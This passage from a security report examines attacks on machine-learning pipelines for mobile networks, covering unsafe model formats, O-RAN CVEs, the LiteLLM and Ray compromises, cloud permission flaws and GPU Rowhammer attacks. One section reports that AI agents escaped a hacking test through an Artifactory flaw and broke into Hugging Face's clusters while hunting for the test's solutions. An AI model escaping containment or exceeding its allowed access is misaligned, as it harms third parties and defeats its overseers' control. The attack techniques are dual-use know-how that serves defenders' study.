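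Safetensors, a safer format from the AI company Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of each, so the loader has no code to execute. The format doesn't detect poisoned weights, though, and the program that opens the file has to get the model's structure from somewhere else.

TensorFlow's format includes the model's structure, as a graph of operations. It doesn't use pickle, so the PyTorch flaw would not affect the service-quality model. But some TensorFlow operations can read and write files, and an attacker can combine them into a harmful model without exploiting any flaw, a technique called TensorAbuse. Upgrading TensorFlow also doesn't remove every old flaw. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), TensorFlow still provides some vulnerable functions to older models so that they keep working, and an attacker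 can exploit these functions by supplying a model in an old format.

Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in vLLM, a server for language models, to run code that replaced the function tracking where each user's data is in GPU memory. When two test users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings at the same time, both got a reply addressed to Alice, although the attack had not changed the model's weights. The experiment did not involve a network model, but similar access to the server behind an xApp would presumably let an attacker alter forecasts in the same way.

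### The record for O-RAN software

Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built the fullest record so far in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*. Their database combines the O-RAN architecture, version 5 of WG11's threat list, 35 research papers, the main open-source O-RAN projects and those projects' CVEs. They included only papers with a working demonstration or an experiment. The database has more than 350 entries and more than 1,250 links between them, so users can search for parts of the network with many listed threats but no published attack.

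OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted the attacks and defences from the papers in about an hour, compared with roughly 15 hours by hand. Two of the researchers then checked the 125 items it produced and judged two to be unsupported and one to be unrelated to O-RAN. Another 24 were fragments of attacks or defences already on the list, so a person still has to clean up the output.

The database contains 27 CVEs in O-RAN software. The CVE catalogue labels the type of weakness behind a flaw, and these CVEs had 21 labels in total. Eleven were memory errors, five concerned programs that use up memory or processor time, and three were internal checks that shut a program down when it gets unexpected input. The other two were a missing authorisation check and poor input validation. Memory errors therefore make up 52% of the labels, but their share of the flaws may differ.

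The earliest of these CVEs date from 2023. CVE-2023-40997 and CVE-2023-40998 are buffer overflows in the library that carries messages between xApps and the rest of the near-real-time RIC. An attacker could crash the library with a malformed packet. An xApp would then get no measurements and could send no commands, even if its model worked correctly.

Villa and colleagues attribute 18 of the 20 CVEs from research papers to fuzzing. Elsewhere they count 23 from papers, which would lower fuzzing's share from 90% to 78%. Three people account for 24 of the 27 CVEs, so the list depends heavily on what those three chose to test. Villa and colleagues recommend that developers keep fuzzing their software and write new components in languages such as Rust or Go, which prevent most memory errors.

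Their comparison of threats with experiments is perhaps more important for trained models than the CVEs are.

| Part of the network | Listed threats | Experimental papers |
|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time RIC | 77 | 25 |
| Non-real-time RIC | 75 | 1 |
| O-Cloud | 72 | 0 |
| SMO | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit | 47 | 1 |
| Radio unit | 43 | 1 |
| Central unit | 34 | 1 |
| Phones | 26 | 0 |
| Link between radio unit and distributed unit | 22 | 4 |

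Operators train and store their models mainly around the non-real-time RIC, the SMO and the O-Cloud, but researchers have barely tested these components. Villa and colleagues think the main reason is convenience, since anyone can set up a near-real-time RIC from open-source code, while a realistic O-Cloud or SMO needs equipment and software from real suppliers. They urge researchers to spend less time on "redundant ML adversarial examples" and more on the rest of the system.

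The zeros mean only that no paper in this collection tested the O-Cloud as part of O-RAN. Security researchers have studied Kubernetes, Linux and containers for years outside telecoms, and much of that work would apply to an O-Cloud. They have also studied phones extensively in ordinary mobile networks.

### Is AIMLFW safe or just untested?

Villa and colleagues found no disclosed CVEs in AIMLFW or in the O-RAN Software Community's non-real-time RIC, SMO software or base-station code.

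Lack of scrutiny seems to explain AIMLFW's CVE record better than unusual safety does. There is little sign that people have tried to break it and failed, as the table lists one paper on the non-real-time RIC and none on the SMO. A project can also have many flaws but few official records. PyTorch, for example, had one official record in 2023 and 217 flaws in its code history. AIMLFW's developers also fix bugs that affect security. One of these, a missing check that let the model-management service accept unregistered models, might well have received a CVE in a more closely watched project.

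A clean record for AIMLFW covers only its own code. The O-RAN Software Community's guide uses version 2.5.1 of the TensorFlow runtime, which dates from August 2021, and researchers have published many TensorFlow flaws since then. The number an attacker could use depends on what the attacker can reach.

Someone who can only request forecasts controls the numbers in the request and the shape of the array that holds them. The guide's sample request uses plain HTTP without a password, so in a system copied from the guide, this could be anyone who can connect to the server. They could trigger only flaws in the operations that the service-quality model uses. One example of this type of flaw is CVE-2020-26270, which let the wrong input to an LSTM or GRU layer, both common in forecasting models, crash the server. However, it was public before version 2.5.1 came out and involves GPU software, which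 the guide's server doesn't need. CVE-2022-23584, a memory error in TensorFlow's PNG reader, is newer than the runtime, but a model that forecasts byte counts doesn't read images.

An attacker who can replace Model.zip has many more options, because the file specifies which operations TensorFlow runs. A substitute model could include the PNG reader and expose its flaw. The attacker might also exploit CVE-2021-41203, which comes from missing checks when TensorFlow loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's state. They could falsify the forecasts without exploiting any flaw, but flaws in the old runtime might also let them take over the server.

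This assessment is based only on the descriptions of the flaws. The community could scan a running installation with little effort to see which flaws are present. Until then, the old runtime appears to pose a modest risk from outside requests and a larger one from anyone who can change the model file.

### The arithmetic of dependencies

TensorFlow is only one dependency. A whole pipeline can have hundreds, since vLLM alone loads 244 shared libraries. Suppose a pipeline has 300 and each has a 0.1% chance per year that an attacker will compromise it. Each then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year safely. If the dependencies are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times:

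1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

That leaves a 26% chance of at least one compromise in a year. The 0.1% is only an illustration. With 0.01% the chance is about 3%, and with 1% it is about 95%.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because many packages share maintainers, build tools and a download site. Suppose the 300 packages belong to 30 maintainers with ten each, and that anyone who steals a maintainer's account can corrupt all ten. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one compromise falls to about 3%, but each incident affects ten packages. The expected number of corrupted packages is still 0.3 a year. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often incidents happen and understates how many packages each one affects.

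Different models also share the same packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found 482 packages in 52 open-source language-model projects. Most appeared in only one project, but a few, including PyTorch, appeared in more than three quarters of the projects. In a different set of projects, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) traces 184 vulnerabilities across seven repositories to TensorFlow alone. Buying ten rApps from ten suppliers may not spread an operator's risk, because all ten could contain the same release of TensorFlow.

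Attackers also have more reason to target a widely used package than an obscure one. The widely used package may be better defended too, so it's hard to say whether popularity raises or lowers the total.

The sum covers deliberate compromise, but ordinary flaws are much more common. Liu and colleagues found that 75.8% of the projects that listed their dependencies in a file allowed at least one dependency version with a known vulnerability.

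### Waiting for a fix

Liu and colleagues also found that half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months after the first affected version came out, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. When maintainers did update to a fixed version, half of the updates came within 11 days of its release. But only 17.3% of the projects had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. Many of these are research projects, and an operator with a maintenance contract should do better, although it still can't patch undisclosed flaws.

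Radio networks add their own delays. Liang and Zhang expect O-RAN to make patching easier, but this doesn't help when the flaw is in the mobile standard itself, because 3GPP has to agree on a change, suppliers have to build it, and operators have to install it. In 2020 the operators' association GSMA confirmed an attack that tracks a phone by watching which extra radio channels the base station switches on for it. 3GPP was still discussing a fix in November 2025.

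*Towards Operator-Empowered Vulnerability Hotfixing for 5G Radio Access Networks* (Kim, Khooi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopgap called Buckler. The base station's supplier adds a few fixed points where the software can inspect messages. When somebody publishes an attack, the operator writes a short rule, and an xApp sends it to the base station. The rule can drop or change a message, or release a phone's connection, and the operator can remove the rule once a permanent fix arrives. Rules can't contain arbitrary code, so they don't give the operator a general way to reprogram the supplier's software.

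In one attack, the attacker asks to connect using a victim's temporary identity, and the base station disconnects the victim. The Buckler rule keeps a list of connected identities and drops any new request that uses one of them. With this rule, a phone that suddenly loses its signal may take slightly longer to reconnect.

Kim and colleagues collected 64 published attacks on the standard. The base station could act before the damage in 43 of them. They wrote working rules against 20 of these, 17 of which the standard still does not fix. Stopping most of the other 23 would require new encryption or authentication, which the phone or the core network would also have to support. On a test base station, the rules raised processor use by no more than 3.8% and took about a third of a second to install. They used open-source base stations in 4G mode, so the rules remain untested on commercial 5G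 equipment.

Buckler wouldn't help with most of the flaws in this record. Kim and colleagues excluded programming errors because they vary by product, and treated the security of the RICs and the xApp supply chain as a separate problem. An operator could still apply the idea to a training pipeline by putting a small filter in front of KServe to reject any request that isn't ten pairs of plausible numbers. The filter would protect an outdated TensorFlow runtime from some malformed requests while the operator tests a newer one, but it wouldn't stop a malicious Model.zip, because KServe fetches that file itself.

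## Attacks and flaws found in live package registries, cloud platforms and model hubs

Attackers have repeatedly broken into the package registries, computing clusters and model hubs that machine-learning engineers use. Most wanted passwords or free computing power. No victim or investigator in the attacks below reported an altered model, though some intruders may have had enough access to alter one.

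Security researchers also break into such services, usually to get the flaws fixed. Their tests are weaker evidence of danger than real attacks are, since they show only that an attack can work. But researchers publish each step, so they often explain the mechanism better than victims do.

| Attack | Way in | What the intruders reached | Scale | Altered model reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test builds, December 2022 | A fake package on a public registry | Files and keys on users' computers | Linux installations over about five days | No |
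| Ray clusters, since late 2023 | A job interface without a password | Whole clusters, credentials, stored models | Thousands of servers in the first campaign, no total for the second | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably a maintainer's stolen credentials | Cloud, database and Kubernetes credentials | Perhaps 2,500 organisations | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Several internal clusters, some internal datasets | One company | No |
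| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The project's own release pipeline | Credentials and remote control of users' machines | One release | No |

### Packages that steal passwords

Anyone can publish on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton from outside PyPI. Bitdefender explains that when a public package has the same name, pip, Python's installer, installs the public version by default. In December 2022, somebody exploited this by putting a different package named torchtriton on PyPI.

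Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the fake package, according to PyTorch. It collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Stable releases were unaffected, so an operator would have been at risk mainly if its engineers were using nightly builds. The cloud-security company Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

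The attacks of 2026 were more serious. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a scanner the project used to look for security flaws in its own software. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they seem to have used credentials stolen that way to bypass LiteLLM's normal release process.

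The malicious code in LiteLLM searched for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and login keys. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded the proxy server. In version 1.82.8, installing the package was enough, because the attackers had added a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The UAE Cyber Security Council attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and warns that the code could also take over Kubernetes clusters and install lasting backdoors.

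It's hard to say how many people this affected. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package over a period of more than five hours to check their systems. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives totals of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

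The second total, 434,000 pipelines, is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM averages about 2,200 a minute, or 88,000 in 40 minutes, and some of those would be older versions. The total is possible because a company can download a package once and pass it to many pipelines, but it may well include pipelines that use LiteLLM and never received the malicious code.

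AIMLFW's service-quality model does not need LiteLLM, but an operator that uses language models to help run its network might install it, and other AI packages can install it automatically as a dependency. On a training server, the malicious code could have stolen the Kubernetes token and the database password, which would let an attacker change the measurements or the training job.

People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its developers had pinned each dependency to a chosen version. AIMLFW's guide does much the same with its old TensorFlow runtime, so an operator who follows it would not automatically receive a malicious new release. Waiting a few days before installing any new version would avoid most attacks as short as this one, but it would also delay genuine fixes. That delay seems acceptable for a training server with no internet connection.

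A wider attack followed in May 2026. LiteLLM, which was not affected, reports in its *Security Update* that attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the official package of the AI company Mistral AI.

On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time the project's own release pipeline built and published a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). It contained malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. After the March attack, the developers had built a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and had begun to sign their container images. Signing did not protect users in October because the pipeline signed the malicious release.

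O-RAN's signature checks have the same weakness, because an attacker who controls a supplier's pipeline can give a malicious xApp a valid signature. LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key and moved to a method that doesn't rely on a stored key. This makes key theft harder but wouldn't stop an attacker who can run the pipeline.

### From a training job to the stored models

The attacks on Ray, software that spreads training over many machines, are the best public example of how an attacker can use a training job to reach a company's models. Users submit jobs through the cluster's control panel, and a job can contain any program. Ray's developers intended the panel for closed networks and did not require a password, but many users put it on the open internet.

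The CVE catalogue lists the missing password as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw, so there is no patched version to install. They advise isolating the cluster from outside access. The security company Oligo found attackers exploiting the open panels in late 2023, and counted thousands of compromised servers by March 2024. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign by a different group, which may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November 2025.

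In the second campaign, the path went roughly like this:

1. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed panel. They didn't have to break in, because Ray ran their commands as it would run anyone's.
2. Ray lets a job choose which machine it runs on, so they sent a copy of their program to every machine in the cluster. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.
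3. On the machines they found credentials, which engineers often pass to jobs as environment variables. These included a password with full control of a database behind a live application.
4. Some machines also held trained models. One had a network drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets.

The evidence for the last steps in this chain is weaker than for the first. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw the malicious jobs running and report that the attackers took the database password. They say only that the attackers could have stolen the models, and they don't report that anyone altered one.

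The attackers had little reason to tamper with models. They mainly mined cryptocurrency, which earns more the longer nobody notices, so they limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid their use of its GPUs. A model that suddenly gave bad answers might have led somebody to look at the cluster.

They could still disrupt training. Rival gangs were fighting over the same machines, and some of their scripts shut down any other process that used more than a quarter of the processor, as a training job often would. This would be an example of the loss-of-service route, even though the attackers had no interest in the model.

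If a mobile operator trained its service-quality model on a cluster like this, an intruder with write access to the store could replace Model.zip with another file. Some of the models on the compromised Ray clusters were pickle files, so a replacement could also have run the attacker's code on the machine that served it.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these were compromised, and some are decoys set up to attract attackers. Oligo sells software for detecting such attacks, but the malicious jobs and mining records are fairly direct evidence that the campaign was real.

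### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a large public hub for models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder broke into its systems in July 2026 through an uploaded dataset, which ran code on one of the hub's machines when the hub's software processed it. The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

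The attack followed much the same sequence as the Ray attacks, with a dataset in place of a training job. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no evidence of changes to the public models or datasets and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. When it published the statement on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

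AI agents carried out the whole intrusion into Hugging Face, in more than 17,000 recorded actions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's solutions. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, but someone with worse aims could have used the same access.

For the test, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet except through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from public registries and keeps local copies. The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. The flaw is also relevant to operators, because companies often put this kind of software in front of their training servers for safety. This is still usually better than letting each server download packages without restriction, but it adds another program to patch.

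An intruder who could change a popular public model might reach thousands of users through ordinary downloads, including operators that use transfer learning. WG11 lists this threat, and the July intrusion came closer to it than any other attack described here. Hugging Face checked its hub for tampering, however, and its reported findings suggest that the intrusion did not go that far.

### What researchers have broken into

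A container normally can't use a GPU by itself, because the GPU's driver belongs to the host machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the container access. In July 2025, researchers at Wiz published a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, the packaged file from which the container starts. One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before any other. Using three lines of build instructions, the researchers made an image that contained a malicious library and set LD_PRELOAD to point to it. The helper loaded the library, and the researchers' code ran on the host with full privileges.

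On a shared server, an attacker could then have read or changed every tenant's data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable toolkit, though many of those would not have let strangers supply container images. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Some providers also run each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that escapes its container would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach other customers.

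AIMLFW's sample installation doesn't use a GPU, so it doesn't need the toolkit. The flaw would matter more to an operator that trains larger models on rented GPUs, or that one day runs other people's AI jobs on AI-RAN servers.

In a managed training service, the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only the program and the data. The program needs a cloud identity with permission to read the data and store the model. In several tests, these identities could do far more than the job required.

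In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two problems in Google's Vertex AI. Training jobs ran under an identity that Google managed, and the researchers used it to read data across the customer's project, far more than the person who submitted the job was allowed to see. They also deployed a malicious model and used its container to copy other fine-tuned models in the project. Google fixed both problems. The tests stayed within a single customer's project, so the danger came from a dishonest colleague, a stolen account or a model from an untrusted source.

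Aqua Security, another security company, reported in May 2025 that Amazon's SageMaker could by default create an identity with access to all of a customer's cloud storage. Ray's setup for Amazon's cloud did the same. Amazon narrowed the default permissions after the report. With the old defaults, malicious code in one training job could have overwritten every model a customer kept in the same account, including models for different parts of a network.

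Wiz had also tested Hugging Face, in April 2024. Its researchers uploaded a malicious model, ran it on the hub's service for trying out models, and got from its container to the underlying Kubernetes server. They concluded that they could then have reached other customers' models. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses they reported. The July intrusion two years later took a similar path from a different starting point, which suggests that running strangers' files safely is hard even for a company that has been warned.

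### Who has to fix what

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Broadly, the provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers from one another, while the customer protects what it puts on the platform, including accounts, permissions and data. The exact division depends on the service.

| Task | Operator's own cluster on rented machines | Managed training service |
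|---|---|---|
| Protect the physical servers and their firmware | Provider | Provider |
| Keep different customers' virtual machines apart | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the operating system, GPU driver and container toolkit | Operator | Mostly the provider |
| Choose and check packages and container images | Operator | Operator, except for the provider's ready-made images |
| Set the training job's permissions | Operator | Operator, often starting from the provider's defaults |
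| Check that the data and the model are sound | Operator | Operator |

Under this division of responsibility, an exposed Ray panel is the customer's fault, and the excessive permissions in Vertex AI were Google's. Responsibility for SageMaker's default identity is harder to assign. The customer was responsible for the job's permissions, but Amazon had chosen the defaults, which many people never change. The Ray case also involves a third party, the developers of the open-source software, who leave its security to whoever installs it.

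The bottom row of the table matters most for network models. No provider promises to detect wrong forecasts, because it can't tell a poisoned model from one that just performs poorly. An operator that moves its training to the cloud can leave much of the patching to the provider but must still check the model's forecasts itself.

In *A Survey on Cloud-Based 6G Deployments*, Atalay, Famili and colleagues (2026) point out that the telecom standards body 3GPP designed its security procedures assuming that the operator controls the underlying machines. If an attacker takes over the container host, a well-designed protocol between two network functions may not help. 3GPP has recognised the problem in a study of virtualisation that lists 27 security issues. One is that containers isolate programs less well than virtual machines do.

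Some operators already run live 5G core networks on Amazon's cloud. O2 Telefónica moved part of its core there in 2024, with about a million customers, and NTT DOCOMO launched a commercial 5G core there in March 2026. These deployments don't involve model training as such. Ericsson's service for supplying rApps, which is built on SageMaker and other Amazon tools, is more directly relevant. Anyone who buys an rApp this way relies on Ericsson to have set the permissions well and on Amazon to isolate its customers from one another.

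Atalay and colleagues also describe how Microsoft retired its private 5G core service in September 2025 while shifting resources towards AI, so its customers had to move to other companies' products. This was much milder than an attack because customers had notice, but an operator that has built its training pipeline around one provider's service could have to make a similar move.

### The Replace&Propagate attack

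Atalay and colleagues list the Replace&Propagate attack among the threats to mobile networks in the cloud. The attack comes from *Understanding the Security Implications of Kubernetes Networking* (Minna, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021). It would work well against a Kubeflow training pipeline because Kubeflow runs each step as a container.

The attacker first gets a company to run a malicious container image. They might publish one under a name similar to a popular image's, change the source code used to build a genuine image, or exploit a flaw in the registry to overwrite an image stored there. The malicious container then contacts the attacker, who uses it to look for passwords, intercept traffic, reach other containers and try to escape onto the host. Any images that developers have built from the malicious one also contain its code.

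By default, every container in a Kubernetes cluster can contact every other. Minna and colleagues argue that engineers underestimate the risk this creates because they picture the cluster as a set of machines isolated from one another. Administrators can write rules to restrict this traffic, but software on the same servers enforces those rules, so an attacker who gets from a container into the host's network settings can bypass them.

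Minna and colleagues set up test clusters that ran ordinary web applications, such as WordPress, and described how this attack would proceed there. They don't mention 5G or trained models in the original paper, and they give no success rates or other measurements.

Later experiments support each half separately. For the first, *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes* (2024) describes a test in which the experimenters published a harmless image, overwrote it in the registry as an attacker with stolen credentials could, and restarted the application. The cluster fetched and ran the new image without reporting a problem. Stolen credentials are a realistic premise, because Docker reported a data breach at its public registry in April 2019.

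Evidence for the second half comes from a test on actual 5G software. *Vulnerability Analysis of eBPF-enabled Containerized Deployments of 5G Core Networks* (2026) used Open5GS, an open-source core network, with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small pieces of code inside the kernel. Core networks use eBPF to move users' traffic faster. In the test, a compromised container with standard network privileges used eBPF to get around the isolation between containers. The experimenters tested one open-source core and plan to test others, so the result may not hold for commercial products. However, a malicious image from a trusted supplier would have the same privileges, and the first half of Replace&Propagate delivers such an image.

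No one seems to have combined the two halves on a pipeline that trains models for communication networks. The easiest step appears to be overwriting the container image used for training. The attack then wouldn't need to spread, because the attacker's code would train every later model.

### Has this happened to an operator?

None of the incidents above is known to have corrupted a mobile operator's model. They are a few well-documented cases from outside telecoms, and the 2,500 organisations in the LiteLLM count could include operators, so we can't tell from these cases whether an operator's model has ever been corrupted.

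Attackers have had the kind of access they would need. Ericsson has published a diagram of an attack with BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor that stays silent until it receives a special packet. In it, the attacker guesses a password for a network-management interface, uses stolen tokens, breaks out of a container onto the Kubernetes host and installs the backdoor there. The attacker then moves from the network's edge to the subscriber databases. Investigators found BPFDoor in the network of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, after a breach in April 2025 that exposed data on nearly 27 million subscribers.

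Security testers have also gained extensive access. The Mobile Network's *Mobile network security researcher issues cloud warning* (2022) reports on Karsten Nohl, whose team attacks companies' networks to test them. Over days and weeks, the team found credentials for one part of an operator's cloud and used them to take control of other parts. Nohl also described a possible attack on the RIC through its host cloud platform. An attacker who got that far could probably reach the models in the RIC's applications, but neither the breach nor the tests are evidence that anybody tried.

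If corrupted network models are absent or nearly so, the simplest explanation is that few attackers want them. Stolen credentials and computing power are easy to sell. To profit from a false traffic forecast, an attacker would have to understand the model, the application that uses it and the network around it, then find a way to make money from worse service in a few cells. A government that wanted to disrupt a rival's network might make the effort. But an intruder with that much access could also switch equipment off directly, or steal subscriber data, which is where the Ericsson diagram ends. There are also few targets so far because operators are still introducing these models.

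Some cases may have gone undetected. A model's accuracy changes as people's habits change, so engineers would probably blame a bad forecast on old data and retrain. If the attacker had corrupted the training data or the notebook, retraining would produce another bad model. Even ordinary malware can go unnoticed for years. The earliest malware investigators found at SK Telecom dated from 2021, more than three years before the company discovered the breach. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but it had automated monitoring and the intruder was generating thousands of events.

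Operators may also know of cases they haven't disclosed. The companies behind PyTorch, LiteLLM and Hugging Face had to tell the public because users needed to change their passwords or remove a package. An operator with a corrupted traffic model has no such reason, since it can replace the model itself and subscribers will notice at most a few days of poor service. Incident reports under the NIS2 Directive go to the authorities, who don't necessarily publish them, and a slightly worse load-balancing model might not be significant enough to report.

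Rarity seems the most likely of the three explanations for now, mainly because altering a model is much less profitable than what attackers already do with the same access. That is a judgement about motives and could easily be wrong. An operator could test the second explanation on its own network by retraining an old model from a trusted copy of the data and code, then comparing its forecasts with those of the model in use. A large difference would give engineers a reason to look for an attack, though it wouldn't prove one.

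## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory and server firmware

The intruders in those incidents got in through a stolen password, a malicious file or an unprotected control panel. In the laboratory, researchers have damaged running models by causing errors that changed the data in a GPU's memory chips. They needed permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU, but no access to the model, and the stored model file stayed intact.

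### How repeated access flips a bit

A running model sits in DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge slowly leaks away, so the memory has to restore, or refresh, it regularly. NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card, refreshes every cell about every 23 milliseconds.

The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Each opening slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The next refresh normally repairs this, but a program that opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes can disturb a neighbouring cell enough to turn a 1 into a 0, or a 0 into a 1. The refresh then preserves the wrong value. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program never writes to the cell that changes, so the usual write permissions don't prevent it.

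Rowhammer gets worse as manufacturers make memory cells smaller. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite tests in which older DDR3 needed about 139,000 row openings before a bit flipped, while DDR4 needed 10,000 and a type of memory common in phones needed 4,800. They measured a minimum of about 12,300 on the A6000 GPU. Chip makers have added a defence that watches for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number, and researchers have repeatedly got around it.

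### Why one bit can ruin a model

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction F. For ordinary values, the weight is:

±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, which is 01110 in binary, and F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768.

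| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. A flip from 1 to 0 can't do this kind of damage, because the bit is already 0.

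One huge weight can ruin the whole model because each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds the results. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.5, so its sum is about 50. If one weight becomes 32,768, the sum rises to about 32,800 and the other 99 inputs barely affect it. This sum feeds into the next layer, and the error may soon exceed 65,504, the largest number the format can hold.

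A traffic-forecasting model might be less fragile than this example. LSTM layers squeeze their sums into a narrow range, which would limit the effect of one huge weight on the rest of the model. A bit flip in the last layer could still produce an absurd forecast, but the operator could reject any forecast above the cell's capacity. A flip that only doubles a weight would be harder to notice, because the model would just seem slightly less accurate.

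### GPUHammer

Lin and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, were the first to cause Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They tested an A6000 in a workstation and an RTX 3080 in a laptop, both of which use GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. They also tested an A100, a data-centre GPU, in the cloud. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips.

Researchers hammered four banks, or blocks of rows, on each GPU for 30 hours per bank with error correction off. They got eight bit flips, all on the A6000. Four banks are about 1% of that card's memory, so the whole card probably has hundreds of weak cells.

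They then used four of the flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight, and two changed a bit in the fraction. The table gives the results for one flip of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
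| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. A single flip in the wrong place made them useless.

These figures are the worst result of 50 attempts on each model. The experimenters couldn't choose which weight to hit, so they moved the model to a different place in memory for each attempt. After eight attempts, the models had already lost on average more than 99% of their original accuracy.

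The test conditions favoured the attack. The attacker's program and the model took turns on the GPU, and the memory manager immediately gave memory freed by one program to the other, so the experimenters could get the model loaded onto a cell they already knew to be weak. They also tried models with 32-bit weights, but none of their bit flips fell on the top exponent bit, though they thought a longer search would probably find some that did. TensorFlow uses 32-bit numbers by default, so the AIMLFW example would probably be a harder target than the models in the table.

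Lin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on CPUs in which bit flips planted backdoors. A backdoor would worry an operator more than a model that collapses to random guessing, because it would be much harder to notice.

### From one flip to the whole server

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead of models. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses in the memory chips. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data, where a bit flip can change them.

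If a bit flip alters an entry in an attacker's page table, one of the attacker's addresses may point to a different part of memory. If that part contains another page table, the attacker can rewrite its address translations and then read or change anything on the GPU, including other tenants' models.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this attack on an A6000 GPU with error correction off. They stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero, and it would work on any model that used that code. The change left the models' weights intact, so comparing the weights in memory with the stored file would not reveal it.

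The three attacks also reached the server's main memory, which a GPU can access directly. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory a device may use, and GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the server only with the IOMMU switched off. With it off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can point them at the operating system's memory and get root access, meaning full control of the machine.

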